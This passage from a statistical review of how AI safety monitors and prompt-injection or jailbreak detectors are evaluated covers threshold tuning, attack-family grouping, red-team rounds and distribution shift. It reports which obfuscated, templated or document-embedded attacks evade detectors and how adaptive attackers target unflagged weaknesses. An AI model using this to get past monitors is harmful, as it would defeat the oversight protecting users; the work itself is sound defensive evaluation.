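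Chen and colleagues used a similar measure with a cut-off of 60% and had a research assistant check the grouping without knowing which pairs the rule had grouped. All 130 pairs from within families read as edited copies, and 98% used the same technique. The assistant also judged 30 pairs that a 50% cut-off would have grouped but the 60% cut-off did not. These all read as edited copies too, so the 60% cut-off splits some real families. No similarity cut-off would reliably group two attacks that use the same trick in completely different words.

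The developer also needs to know which shared feature of the cases matters. Tehabsim and colleagues put 850 different harmful requests into the SAA template with its optimised string, and the detector on Llama-3 caught only 0.7% of them. When they removed the string and kept the requests, it caught 96.9%. The detector missed nearly all the original prompts because of how the attack was built, so grouping them by request would not have shown that they were related.

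Grouping is harder when attacks combine two parts, as they often do, such as a template and a request. Suppose the 50 attacks come from putting the same ten requests into each of five templates. If the developer groups every pair that shares a template or a request, all 50 end up in one group, leaving none to tune on. The developer can instead test one attack at a time, tune on the 36 attacks that share neither its template nor its request, and ignore the other 13 in that round.

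*The Model's Tell* (2026), which covers attacks that try to extract confidential text from a model's context, uses three separate test sets: one with new confidential text and familiar attack templates, one with familiar text and new templates, and one where both are new. Comparing results across the three can show whether the detector depends on familiar text, familiar templates, or both.

### When there are only a few families

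Grouped cross-validation removes the bias from related cases but cannot make up for having too few attack families. Tehabsim and colleagues' detector caught an average of 74% of attacks across the 12 families on Llama-3. If those families were a random sample of attack methods, the 95% margin of error on that average would be about 18 percentage points, even with more than 3,700 attack prompts. Three of the 12 are versions of one paraphrasing method, so the true margin is probably wider. Tehabsim and colleagues note that their own error bars cover only uncertainty within the families they tested.

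A good result on a few attack families is also weak evidence about new ones. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector for attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions, withholding each of four attack families in turn. The detector caught an average of 99.98% of the withheld attacks with no false alarms, so performance does not always fall on new families. But even if the four families were a random sample, catching all four would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with missing up to 53% of new families.

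When there are few families, the developer should report each family's detection rate separately. An average of 74% would not show that the detector on Llama-3 misses almost all SAA prompts.

### A tuned threshold on new templates

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) is the closest of the studies discussed here to the developer's problem, because Xiao tuned only the threshold of a finished classifier. The classifier, DonkeyRail, compares an email agent's reply with the records the agent has read. It raises an alarm if the wording is too similar, because the reply may be passing on an attacker's instructions to the next agent.

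Xiao set the threshold on 192 legitimate replies. They covered four tasks, such as quoting a record or acknowledging a meeting, with six request templates per task and eight records per template. The threshold was just above the fourth-highest score, which allowed at most three false alarms. For 192 new independent replies from the same source, the ranking formula predicts at most about four false alarms on average.

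The threshold raised no alarms on the tuning replies, which is possible only if the four highest scores were tied. Xiao then tested it on replies that used new request templates and new record formats, 192 from each of two models. It raised 15 false alarms (7.8%) on replies from GPT-6 Luna and 69 (35.9%) on replies from GPT-6.1 Sol. In an earlier test, where the test replies used the same request templates as the tuning replies but different records, the tuned threshold raised no false alarms.

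These results fit the duplicate example, but they do not prove that shared templates caused the problem. Xiao changed the templates and the record formats together and says the effect cannot be attributed to either one alone. The earlier test also used a different mix of tasks. Leaving out one template at a time within the tuning set could help separate the effect of templates from that of record formats, because the formats would stay the same.

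Tuning DonkeyRail's threshold for few false alarms also eliminated most of its detections. Nineteen of the GPT-6 Luna replies carried an instruction that the next two agents followed. DonkeyRail caught 11 of them at its default threshold and only one at the tuned threshold.

Xiao's confidence intervals show how much related cases reduce precision. At the default threshold, DonkeyRail flagged 70 of the 192 legitimate GPT-6 Luna replies, or 36%. The usual formula for independent cases gives a 95% interval of about 30% to 43%. Xiao resampled whole templates instead and got an interval of 22% to 52%, about as wide as 40 independent replies would give. Some of the extra width comes from letting the mix of tasks vary between resamples.

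### Trained classifiers on withheld sources and attack types

Fomin and Akhi measured larger drops, but they trained a new classifier for each split, so the drops mainly reflect what the classifiers failed to learn. Threshold tuning did not inflate these results, because Fomin's main comparison uses AUROC, which involves no threshold, and Akhi used a fixed cut-off of 0.5. A developer who retunes only the threshold of a finished monitor should not expect drops of the same size.

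Fomin trained activation probes on four language models, using about 105,000 prompts from the 18 datasets. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation gave AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999. The AUROCs fell to between 0.829 and 0.920 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. The reported gaps between the two methods range from 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded figures for the smallest model differ by 16.9.

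Eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only benign prompts, so a probe could do well by recognising a prompt's source. Fomin trained another classifier to identify the dataset from the activations, and it reached 89.1% accuracy. Part of the gap may also come from combining the scores of many separately trained probes into one AUROC, because their scales may not match. However, accuracy on individual datasets also fell, by 1.2 to 25.4 points on the six with an official test set.

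The best threshold also varied between datasets. For one model, the threshold with the highest F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so a threshold tuned on one set of sources may be far from the best one for another.

Fomin's results also depended on the choice of groups. When Fomin left one dataset at a time out of training, the probe was right on 71.1% of prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests. When Fomin left out both together, this fell to 44.6%. The two collections are similar, so leaving out only one had kept prompts much like the test prompts in the training data.

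Akhi fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes. On a random split, it was 100% accurate, but 70.1% of test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. When Akhi withheld three attack types from training (attacks in code or altered spelling, attacks split into pieces, and attacks in other languages), accuracy fell to 75.5%. Calling every test prompt an attack would have scored 66.0%.

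The shared openings were probably not the main reason for this drop. Akhi also used new documents and new attack wordings for the types that stayed in training, and the classifier caught all of those attacks, but it caught only 18.2% of the attacks in code or altered spelling. In a separate comparison, adding 24 examples of two withheld types to the training data raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5%. When Akhi tested only on attack templates that the added examples had not used, accuracy still rose from 80.6% to 97.6%. In this dataset, attack types are the groups that matter most.

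The added examples also caused false alarms. Akhi wrote 50 harmless prompts in code or altered spelling, and the share the classifier correctly passed fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. The training data had no benign prompts in that form, so the classifier had learned to treat the form as a sign of an attack.

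## What changes when attacks and monitor are developed against each other?

An analyst draws the second set of paths from the same known model as the first, and the exercise rule does not affect the stock price. In the interest-rate swap example, the second simulation took about 65 seconds.

A new round of red-teaming takes much longer and does not repeat the old one. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), six people attacked successive versions of a monitor for two months. They could see the monitor's scores and made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions. Two weaknesses they found led to changes in the final algorithm. The paper reports that the monitor caught one kind of attack in 528 of 644 sessions (82%) and another in all 29. Those sessions were part of the exercise that shaped the algorithm, so the figures are not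 a fresh test of it.

People who attack a monitor learn what it catches and try something else. The US standards agency NIST says security evaluations must keep changing because adversaries tailor their techniques to particular targets and defences.

The attacks in a red-team set depend on the monitor, because the monitor influenced which attacks people tried and kept. Cross-fitting stops a case from influencing the threshold applied to it, but it can't remove this dependence, however the stored attacks are split.

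Benign cases are more like simulated paths, because most users are not trying to get past the monitor. The developer can measure the false-positive rate on newly logged traffic after each change, so the detection rate is harder to re-estimate.

### How the same attacks can give 0%, 80% or 95%

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of attacks. A red team makes 500 attempts, the monitor misses 100, and the developer stores only those 100 because they are the failures to fix. The monitor's detection rate on the stored attacks is 0%, whatever its rate on attacks in general.

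Now suppose the monitor is a prompted model whose verdicts vary at random, with the same 80% chance of catching any attack each time it scores one. If the developer scores the 100 stored attacks again, the monitor catches about 80 of them. A developer who had edited the prompt in the meantime might credit the edit with raising detection from 0% to 80%, although the old prompt would have caught about as many.

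An activation probe gives the same text nearly the same score every time, so it would still miss almost all 100. For monitors in between, let *μ* be the overall detection rate and *ρ* the correlation between two verdicts on the same attack. If *p* is the chance of catching a particular attack, the chance of a miss followed by a catch is (1 − *p*)*p*. This averages *μ*(1 − *μ*)(1 − *ρ*) over all attacks. Dividing by the chance of a miss, 1 − *μ*, gives

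expected detection rate on rescoring = *μ*(1 − *ρ*).

With *μ* = 80% and *ρ* = 0.5, an unchanged monitor would appear to improve from 0% to 40%.

The developer can measure this rebound by rescoring the stored attacks with both the old and new monitors. Dingeto and Leeney (2026), in *AgentRedBench*, used this kind of control to test a guard, a small classifier that screens the data an AI agent reads from business software. They took scenarios in which an attack on the unguarded agent had succeeded at least once, then reran the same attacks with and without the guard. For agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the attack success rate fell from 87.1% without the guard to 11.0% with it, a drop of 76.1 percentage points. Without the unguarded rerun, they might have compared the 11.0% with the original 100% and credited the guard with 89 points.

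The same rebound can appear in tests of ability. When building *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) rejected any question that leading language models answered correctly. When they tested eight models on the finished exam, accuracy ranged from 2.7% to 13.4%. They attribute the non-zero scores to randomness in the models' answers and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

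Selection can also distort comparisons between models. Dingeto and Leeney started with 1,731 candidate scenarios and kept 215, all of which had worked at least partly against Haiku during development. In the main test, attacks succeeded in 79.5% of these scenarios against Haiku and 32.1% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. They call the absolute rates upper bounds and rely on the ranking of the models instead. But the filter selected for Haiku's weaknesses and not for Sonnet's, so it may also affect the ranking and may explain some of the 47-point gap.

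A developer who tests a new monitor only on attacks that beat the old one gives the new monitor a similar advantage. Suppose each monitor catches 80% of attacks, their errors are independent, and each gives the same verdict when rerun on the same attack. On the attacks that beat the old monitor, the new one would catch about 80% and the old one 0%.

Finally, suppose the developer patches the old monitor until it catches 95 of the 100 stored attacks. If the patches only recognise those particular attacks, the monitor will still catch about 80% of new attacks from the original source. If the patches work equally well on everything the old monitor would have missed, it will catch 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 99%. The 95% figure is consistent with both outcomes, and it is even less useful for predicting how the patched monitor will perform against a red team that has studied it, because that team will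 make different attacks.

### A tuning loop in a biosecurity system

*A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (Meng and Zhang, 2025) describes a system with this kind of patching built in. A guard checks each request before it reaches a language model, then checks the model's answer. An automated attacker revises its prompts based on the results of earlier ones. When a prompt gets through, the system turns it into a new guard rule, a threshold adjustment or a training example for the language model.

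The paper says its thresholds minimise successful attacks on a held-out validation set, within a false-positive budget. It does not give the set's size or the budget, or say whether the set overlaps the test prompts.

Meng and Zhang tested the guard with three keyword lists of increasing strictness on the same 60 prompts, 30 harmful and 30 safe. The middle list caught 18 harmful prompts and flagged two safe ones, while the strictest caught 22 and flagged 13. They judged the middle list the best balance, so its reported rates come from the same prompts used to choose it. With only three lists to choose from, the resulting optimistic bias is probably a smaller problem than sampling error. Catching 18 of 30 harmful prompts gives a 95% interval of about 41% to 77% for the catch rate.

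A separate test used the automated attacker before and after the language model's safety training. The detection rate rose from 67.4% to 91.0%, and the false-positive rate fell from 26.8% to 2.7%. Meng and Zhang describe the attack prompts as adaptive, which suggests at least some were new, but they don't say whether the final test excluded prompts that had already become guard rules or training examples.

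The test prompts also seem to have changed between the two measurements. Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, rose from 75.2% to 86.8%. The three rates are consistent with one another only if roughly 55% of the prompts were harmful before training and 16% afterwards. These shares are approximate because the published rates are averages over many runs. A different mix does not by itself change the detection rate, but different prompts may be easier or harder to catch, so the before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the system.

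### Freezing the monitor and commissioning a new round

The closest equivalent to a second simulation is a new round of attacks on a frozen monitor. Before the round starts, the developer freezes everything that affects whether the monitor raises an alarm, including the prompt, the threshold and the definition of a case. The developer also decides in advance how many attacks to commission, what the red team may know about the monitor, and what counts as a successful attack.

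The red team has to record every attempt, including those the monitor catches, because the developer needs the total to calculate the detection rate. The developer calculates this rate once and reports it. If the developer later patches the monitor, the reported rate applies only to the version before the patch.

Getting a precise figure this way requires many independent attacks. Halving the 11-point margin of error on the running example's 80% detection rate would take 200.

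The developer learns more from a new round if it also includes new attackers. Dingeto and Leeney trained their guard on attacks written by two Anthropic models. It caught 132 of 133 attacks (99.2%) by the same two models in business applications left out of training. The same guard, with its threshold unchanged, caught 85.5% of attacks written by GPT-5.4-mini and 90.0% of those by Gemini 3 Flash.

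Threshold tuning probably did not cause most of this drop, because the guard had been trained on the first two models' writing. The published interval of 81% to 90% for the 85.5% figure is too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 269 pieces of text were independent, when they came from only 96 scenarios.

A benchmark's maintainers can get part of the benefit of a fresh round by controlling access to the test cases. Dingeto and Leeney keep their scenarios private, run the tests themselves and return mainly summary results. They also leave about a fifth of the scenarios out of even the most detailed feedback and plan to replace those scenarios with each major version. Reusing a held-out set is a problem because developers learn from repeated testing, and these restrictions limit how much they can learn.

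### Replayed attacks and live ones

Replaying recorded attacks takes few resources and lets the developer compare two monitors on identical cases, but a recorded attack can't change in response to the monitor. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks written without feedback from their probe, and they say the test measures how well the probe intercepts recorded attacks, not how attackers would adapt to it.

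Dingeto and Leeney measured how much difference adaptation makes when no guard is present. They ran 96 scenarios against Haiku in three ways and counted a scenario as a success if any attempt worked at least partly.

| Attack procedure | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 55.2% |
| The same attack, up to three attempts | 68.8% |
| Up to three attempts, revised after each failure | 77.1% |

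Repeating an identical attack added 13.6 percentage points because the model's responses varied. Revising the attack added another 8.3 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to +21, so the benefit of adaptation could be zero or large. If the true difference is 8.3 points, it would take about 220 scenarios for the interval to exclude zero. Three attempts on an unguarded model are also weak evidence of what a persistent team could do against a monitor.

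When attackers can retry, the detection rate per attempt doesn't capture the whole risk. If a monitor has a 95% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The developer should therefore report how many attempts the red team could make and how often at least one succeeded, as well as the detection rate per attempt.

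Live rounds are a poor way to measure the effect of a patch. If detection rises from one round to the next, the monitor may have improved, or the second team may have been less skilled. Replaying the same attacks against the monitor before and after the patch removes differences between teams. The developer can use replay to compare versions and a live round to estimate how often the final version catches attackers who are adapting to it.

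### How much a clean round can show

If a new round of red-teaming finds no attack that gets past the monitor, the developer still has to judge how strong that evidence is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) studies the same question for language models, where the failure is a harmful output rather than a missed attack.

If a test has no failures in 520 independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.57%, by the same calculation as for false alarms.

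Kaur also asks how much a result should shift belief between two possible failure rates, one twice the other. The table converts the paper's figures for 520 trials into odds.

| The two rates compared | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 14 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
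| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.9 to 1 for the higher rate |

A clean result is strong evidence against common failures but almost no evidence about rare ones. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest shift in the odds that one result can produce within a fixed testing budget. Even with 100,000 trials, a clean result can't double the odds in favour of the lower of two possible failure rates if the higher one is below about 0.0014%.

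At a failure rate of 1%, 520 trials should produce about five failures, so seeing only one is evidence for the lower rate, and seeing none is stronger evidence for it. The paper presents it as a surprise that a clean result outweighs a single observed failure at the 1% rate, but both results support the same conclusion. A failure that the red team can reproduce also proves that the weakness exists, and no clean result can rule that out.

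All these calculations assume roughly independent trials. In an adaptive campaign, each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. An independent repeat must start with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. By this standard, the 100,000 attacks that Brown and colleagues collected from six people count as only a handful of trials.

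Counting campaigns makes a clean result much weaker evidence. After one clean campaign, the 95% upper limit on the chance that another campaign would succeed is 95%. The limit falls to 45% after five clean campaigns and to 10% after 29.

The value of a clean campaign also depends on how well the red team can tell a weak monitor from a strong one. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a weak system and 10% of the time against a strong one, so a failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is strong by nine. If the campaign would also succeed 85% of the time against the strong system, a failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5.

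Kaur recommends measuring the first of these success rates with a positive control, a system known to have the weakness. A monitor developer could ask the red team to attack an older version with a known gap, without telling them about the gap. If they miss it, their failure to beat the new version means little. The success rate against a strong system is harder to measure because it requires a system already known to be acceptably safe.

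## How do fixed thresholds behave on new data, and how much of the change is optimism?

When a fixed threshold gives a different false-positive rate on new data, the change can come from optimism, sampling noise or distribution shift. The first two have predictable sizes, so a developer can work out how much of the change they explain and attribute the rest to shift.

Suppose the developer sets the threshold at rank *r* among *m* benign cases and then tests it on *k* new ones. The ranking formula gives the optimism. Noise enters twice, because a different tuning sample would have given a different threshold and a different test sample would have given a different count. If the cases are independent and there is no shift, the standard error of the gap between the two rates is about

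√(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*m* + 1/*k*)),

where *p* is the expected rate on new cases. With 100 benign cases for tuning, 100 for testing and a 1% budget, the optimism is about one percentage point and the standard error about two. A single test of that size can't reveal the optimism, even though it doubles the false-positive rate.

### A probe for cyber misuse

Alfano and colleagues, who built a probe at Reflection AI to monitor its model Beam, had far more data. They divided about 65,000 conversations into training, validation and test sets. About half the conversations came from deployment, a third from automated red-teaming, and the rest from the vendors Gray Swan and Handshake. Conversations grouped together in the source data always went into the same set.

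The probe has one threshold for user requests and another for the model's reasoning, answers and actions. The researchers first set each threshold to flag 5% of benign chunks of its kind, which fixed the distance between the two. They then moved both together until at most 5% of the 3,846 benign validation sessions raised an alarm, which allows 192 alarms, or 4.99%. The ranking formula gives an expected rate of 193/3,847, or 5.02%, on new sessions, so the expected optimism is about 0.025 percentage points.

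The paper gives a standard error of 0.52 points for the 5.44% measured on the test sessions. This is larger than the 0.39 from the usual formula because the paper resamples related sessions together. Both figures treat the threshold as exact. Allowing for noise in the threshold as well raises the standard error to about 0.7 points, so the increase of 0.45 points could easily be noise.

The 0.025 points account only for the choice of threshold. For each of six probe designs, the researchers also used validation results to compare 108 combinations of settings, which could favour probes whose benign scores happened to be low on the validation set. At the 5% setting, the six selected probes averaged 5.8% on the test set, while three prompted language models averaged 5.3%. At the 1% setting, both groups averaged about 1.0%, so these results show little sign of a large selection effect.

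The overall rate was similar on the validation and test sets, partly because they contained nearly the same mix of sources. Individual sources had very different rates at the same thresholds.

| Source of test sessions | Benign sessions flagged | Harmful sessions detected |
|---|---|---|
| Automated red-teaming | 2.5% | 97.8% |
| Deployment data | 6.9% | 92.5% |
| Handshake | 9.6% | 98.1% |
| Gray Swan | 19.3% | 89.8% |
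| All | 5.4% | 94.1% |

The Gray Swan false-positive rate has a standard error of 8.6 points, but the difference between the red-teaming and deployment data is still clear. If all benign traffic resembled the deployment data, the false-positive rate would be about 6.9%, even if the monitor and that kind of session stayed the same.

On ordinary coding work, the rate moved the other way, to 0.56%. Most coding sessions presumably contain little that resembles hacking, whereas the researchers describe their validation sessions as challenging.

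On CyberSecEval, a collection of cybersecurity prompts, the probe flagged 5.73% of 750 benign requests and caught 78.7% of 1,000 harmful ones. The 5.73% can't be compared directly with the 5% target, because CyberSecEval tests single requests against the request threshold, while the target applies to whole sessions, in which any chunk can raise the alarm. In wholly benign test sessions, the probe flagged only 0.80% of chunks. The CyberSecEval rate is about seven times as high, probably because its benign requests came from a test of false refusals and all concern cybersecurity.

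The researchers also replayed attacks by Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had received no feedback from the probe. Of 15,507 recorded attacks on Beam, 1,282 (8.27%) had succeeded. The probe flagged 1,195 of these successes (93%) by the end of the model's response, close to the 94% detection rate on harmful test sessions. This left 0.56% of all attacks both successful and unflagged. The result is weaker when counted by task. Shade had succeeded at least once on 77 of 88 harmful tasks, and 16 still had at least one unflagged success. An attacker who could see the alarms would presumably concentrate on those 16 tasks.

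### Thresholds carried to other collections

Karne set thresholds for seven monitors so that each flagged 1% of WildChat prompts. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chatbot conversations, after the same filtering. The LMSYS set was 79% English, compared with 46% for the WildChat set, and 28% of its prompts contained markers where someone had removed personal information. Karne doesn't say which difference caused the extra alarms.

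Even new prompts from the same collection may not match the old ones. On 2,000 other harmless WildChat prompts, the text classifier Qwen3Guard flagged 1.4% and Llama Guard 3 flagged 1.9%. The standard error is about 0.24 points, so Qwen3Guard's excess over 1% could be noise. Llama Guard 3's rate is nearly four standard errors above 1%, so the new prompts probably differed from the old ones in some way.

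One of the seven monitors, gpt-oss-safeguard, had a further source of noise. Its scores were bunched so close to 1 that its threshold was within a hundred-millionth of 1, and 17% to 25% of its verdicts on the harmful requests changed from one run to the next. Karne took a majority vote over three runs. The standard error above assumes that a monitor gives the same case the same score every time.

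Tehabsim and colleagues tuned on a much smaller and tidier set: 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They set thresholds to flag 5% of these prompts, then applied them to benign prompts that real users had typed, taken from the ToxicChat collection. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on the language model it monitored. With only 200 tuning prompts, optimism accounts for about half a percentage point of the increase.

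Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, applied thresholds to still more distant data, using three released prompt-injection detectors (ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2). Biswas set each threshold to flag 1% of 399 benign standalone prompts, then froze it. The new benign cases were 778 documents and tables, 398 prompts from a jailbreak collection, and 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks.

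| Detector | Documents | Jailbreak collection | Trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 39.7% | 1.3% | 46.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger | 14.5% | 16.6% | 19.2% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller | 2.7% | 19.6% | 13.0% |

The ranking formula predicts a rate of 1.25% on new prompts from the original source. ProtectAI-v2's rate on the jailbreak collection is nearly the same, at 1.3%, and the smaller Prompt-Guard-2's rate on documents is 2.7%, about two standard errors above the prediction. The other seven rates are far too high to be explained by optimism or noise.

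### Splitting the change into three parts

The next table applies the same calculation to all four studies. The standard error is for the gap that would arise without any shift, and the last column is the new rate minus both the tuned rate and the optimism. The calculation for Karne assumes that the second set of prompts was about as large as the first. All columns after the two rates are in percentage points.

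| Threshold and new data | Tuned rate | New rate | Optimism | Standard error | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfano and colleagues, same corpus | 4.99% | 5.44% | 0.025 | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| Alfano and colleagues, coding sessions | 4.99% | 0.56% | 0.025 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| Karne, second chat collection | 1.0% | 2.0% to 3.6% | 0.01 | 0.1 | +1.0 to +2.6 |
| Tehabsim and colleagues, real users | 5.0% | 11.6% to 27.2% | 0.5 | 1.9 | +6 to +22 |
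| Biswas, three other sources | 1.0% | 1.3% to 46.0% | 0.25 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0 to +45 |

Shift accounts for nearly all of the change wherever the rate clearly changed. Gao's certified AgentDojo threshold and the threshold Xiao tested on new templates also flagged far more benign cases than the ranking formula predicts. Optimism always makes the new rate worse on average, while shift can make it better or worse.

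These studies are not a representative sample of monitoring problems, because most of the researchers were looking for shift. They also set their thresholds to meet a false-alarm budget, which produces little optimism. A developer who maximised Youden's J on 50 attacks and 100 benign cases would have around four points of optimism, more than the whole shift Karne found.

### When a new threshold helps and when it doesn't

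When the data shift, setting a new threshold on benign cases from the new source restores the false-positive rate but may reduce detection. When Karne reset the thresholds to flag 1% of the second chat collection, every monitor missed more attacks. Karne counted misses among 344 harmful requests that the language model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. WildGuard, another text classifier, missed 177 of them with the old threshold and 258 with the new one. Qwen3Guard's misses rose from 245 to 330.

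For some of the detectors Biswas tested, no threshold would work. One group of attacks hid instructions in documents to change the model's task, for example by making it answer in another language. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 31% of these documents at the frozen threshold, but it also flagged 40% of benign documents. Flagging only 1% of benign documents required raising the threshold to the top of the scale, where the detector missed 99% of the attacks. The scores didn't separate attacks from benign documents, so moving the threshold could only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

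Biswas contrasts this with a prompted language model that missed 80% of the same attacks at its frozen threshold despite an AUROC of 0.909. The paper attributes the misses entirely to a misplaced threshold. That may be right, since the threshold flagged only 0.1% of benign documents and could have been lower. But Biswas doesn't report how many attacks the model would catch if it flagged 1% of benign documents, and Gao's results showed that a high AUROC doesn't settle the question.

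### The right rate for the wrong attacks

A detection rate can be free of optimism and still be measured on attacks that matter less. Karne asked whether monitors catch the harmful requests that a language model would answer. Karne sent each of the 647 requests to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, eight times at each level of bluntness, and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 340 of the indirect versions and only 12 of the blunt ones.

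The table gives detection rates for the indirect versions, at the thresholds that flag 1% of WildChat.

| Monitor | Requests the model refused | Requests the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard (compares activations with examples) | 66% | 24% |

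The linear probe caught 43% of all the indirect requests, and tuning on benign prompts didn't inflate that figure. But the probe caught only 21% of the indirect requests that got an answer.

The refused and answered groups contain different requests, so the model might have answered the milder ones. Karne checked this by splitting the requests into eight harm categories. In every category, the four text classifiers together caught a larger share of refused requests than of answered ones. Loosening the thresholds to flag 10% of benign prompts narrowed the difference but did not remove it.

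An alarm on a refused request can identify a user who is about to rephrase it, so Karne slightly overstates the case in arguing that catching a request the model would refuse anyway adds nothing. But a developer who wants to know how much harm the monitor prevents still needs the second column.

### Constitutional Classifiers++ in production

Cunningham and colleagues set the first two systems they tested to flag 0.1% of WildChat, and both refused a smaller share of production traffic than that. A third system, whose second stage had the same target, refused 0.036%. A fourth flagged 0.050% of live traffic during a month-long run that began in December 2025.

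Optimism would push these rates above 0.1%, so the lower rates must have another cause. Production traffic probably contained fewer suspicious-looking conversations than WildChat did. The third system's design also reduced its rate, because the second classifier could refuse only exchanges that the first had passed to it.

The researchers did tune the weights for combining two classifiers' scores on test data. They chose the weights that let through the fewest attacks in a test set of about 7,000 exchanges. Equal weights did almost as well for the combination of a probe and a small classifier, so the optimism from tuning that combination is probably small. The test exchanges came only from red-teamers whose work was never in the training data, which is a form of grouping by author.

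Sampling noise is a bigger problem in their live red-teaming results. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| Single classifier for whole exchanges | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
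| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability. If the system were no more robust than the previous generation, and attempts were independent, it would still account for at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. Attempts by the same person are related, which weakens the comparison further. The researchers also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems, which changed the attackers' task.

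### Why simulated paths don't shift

This problem doesn't arise when an analyst values an exercise rule on a second simulation, as *On the Hull-White model with volatility smile for Valuation Adjustments* (2024) does for Bermudan options on interest-rate swaps. Both sets of paths come from the same equations with the same parameters, so only look-ahead bias and random error can make the two prices differ.

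Shift returns when a bank uses the rule in a real market, because the equations may describe that market badly. Rigby, Frey and Schlögl (2026), in *If Not Now, Then When?*, simulated a market in which a stock's volatility varies at random. One bank knew the correct model and used it to decide when to exercise an American put. Another used a simpler model fitted to the market prices of European options. This was either Black-Scholes, which assumes constant volatility, or Dupire's model, in which volatility depends only on the date and the stock price.

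Rigby and colleagues then applied each bank's rule to paths from the true model. The correct model's rule earned the most on average in every version of the market they tried. Dupire's model beat Black-Scholes when volatility tended to rise as the stock fell, but did worse when volatility tended to rise with the stock. The team calculated the exercise boundaries mainly on a grid of prices, without fitting them to simulated payoffs, so look-ahead bias can't account for the lost value.

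Updating the Black-Scholes model more often to match new European option prices did not reliably improve its exercise decisions. Resetting a monitor's threshold has the same weakness. The developer can match the benign alarm rate exactly on new traffic and still have a monitor whose scores don't separate attacks from harmless use.

### What cross-validation can detect

Cross-validation reuses the cases the developer already has. If Alfano and colleagues had cross-fitted their threshold on the validation sessions, they would have got a rate of about 5.0%, which would have predicted the test set rate well but not the rate on the coding sessions.

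Leaving out one whole source at a time, as Fomin did with datasets, reveals more. A threshold set only on the automated red-teaming sessions would have flagged too many of the deployment sessions, and the developer could have seen this before release. But the result for one source may be a poor guide to the result for another. In Biswas's study, the same ProtectAI-v2 threshold flagged 1.3% of benign cases from one new source and 46% from another.

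Biswas also tested whether the size of a shift can be predicted from how different the new attacks look. A classifier distinguished the original attacks from each new group almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00, even for the jailbreak prompts, which all three detectors caught well. How different a group of attacks looked therefore didn't predict whether it would get past the detectors.

### What live alarm rates add

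After release, the developer can estimate the false-positive rate by counting alarms on real traffic, without labelling anything. If one interaction in 10,000 is an attack and the false-positive rate is 1%, almost every alarm is false, so the overall alarm rate is close to the false-positive rate. In 10,000 independent interactions, the developer expects about 100 alarms, with a standard deviation of about ten. A rise to 130 would be hard to explain by chance.

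The more often a developer checks the alarm count, the more likely it is that at least one check will show a high count by chance, so the developer needs a rule that allows for repeated checks. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes one for safety classifiers, based on running totals. Suppose the normal alarm rate is 1% and the developer wants to detect a rise to 2%. Each alarm adds 0.69 to the total, the logarithm of 2%/1%, and each interaction without an alarm subtracts 0.01, the logarithm of 99%/98%. If the total would fall below zero, it is set to zero. The total tends to fall by about 0.3 per 100 interactions at the normal rate and to rise by about 0.4 at 2%. The system warns of drift when the total crosses a limit.

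The paper estimates normal rates from an initial period without drift, then replays traffic to set the limits. Because the estimates are uncertain, it repeats the replay with a range of plausible normal rates and accepts limits only if false warnings stay within an allowance. Setting these limits is also a form of tuning, and ignoring the uncertainty would make the warning system look more reliable than it is. In the paper's simulated drift, one family of attacks grows steadily to 30% of traffic.

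A rise in alarms could come from an attack campaign or from a harmless change in what users do, and someone has to read a sample of the flagged interactions to find out which.

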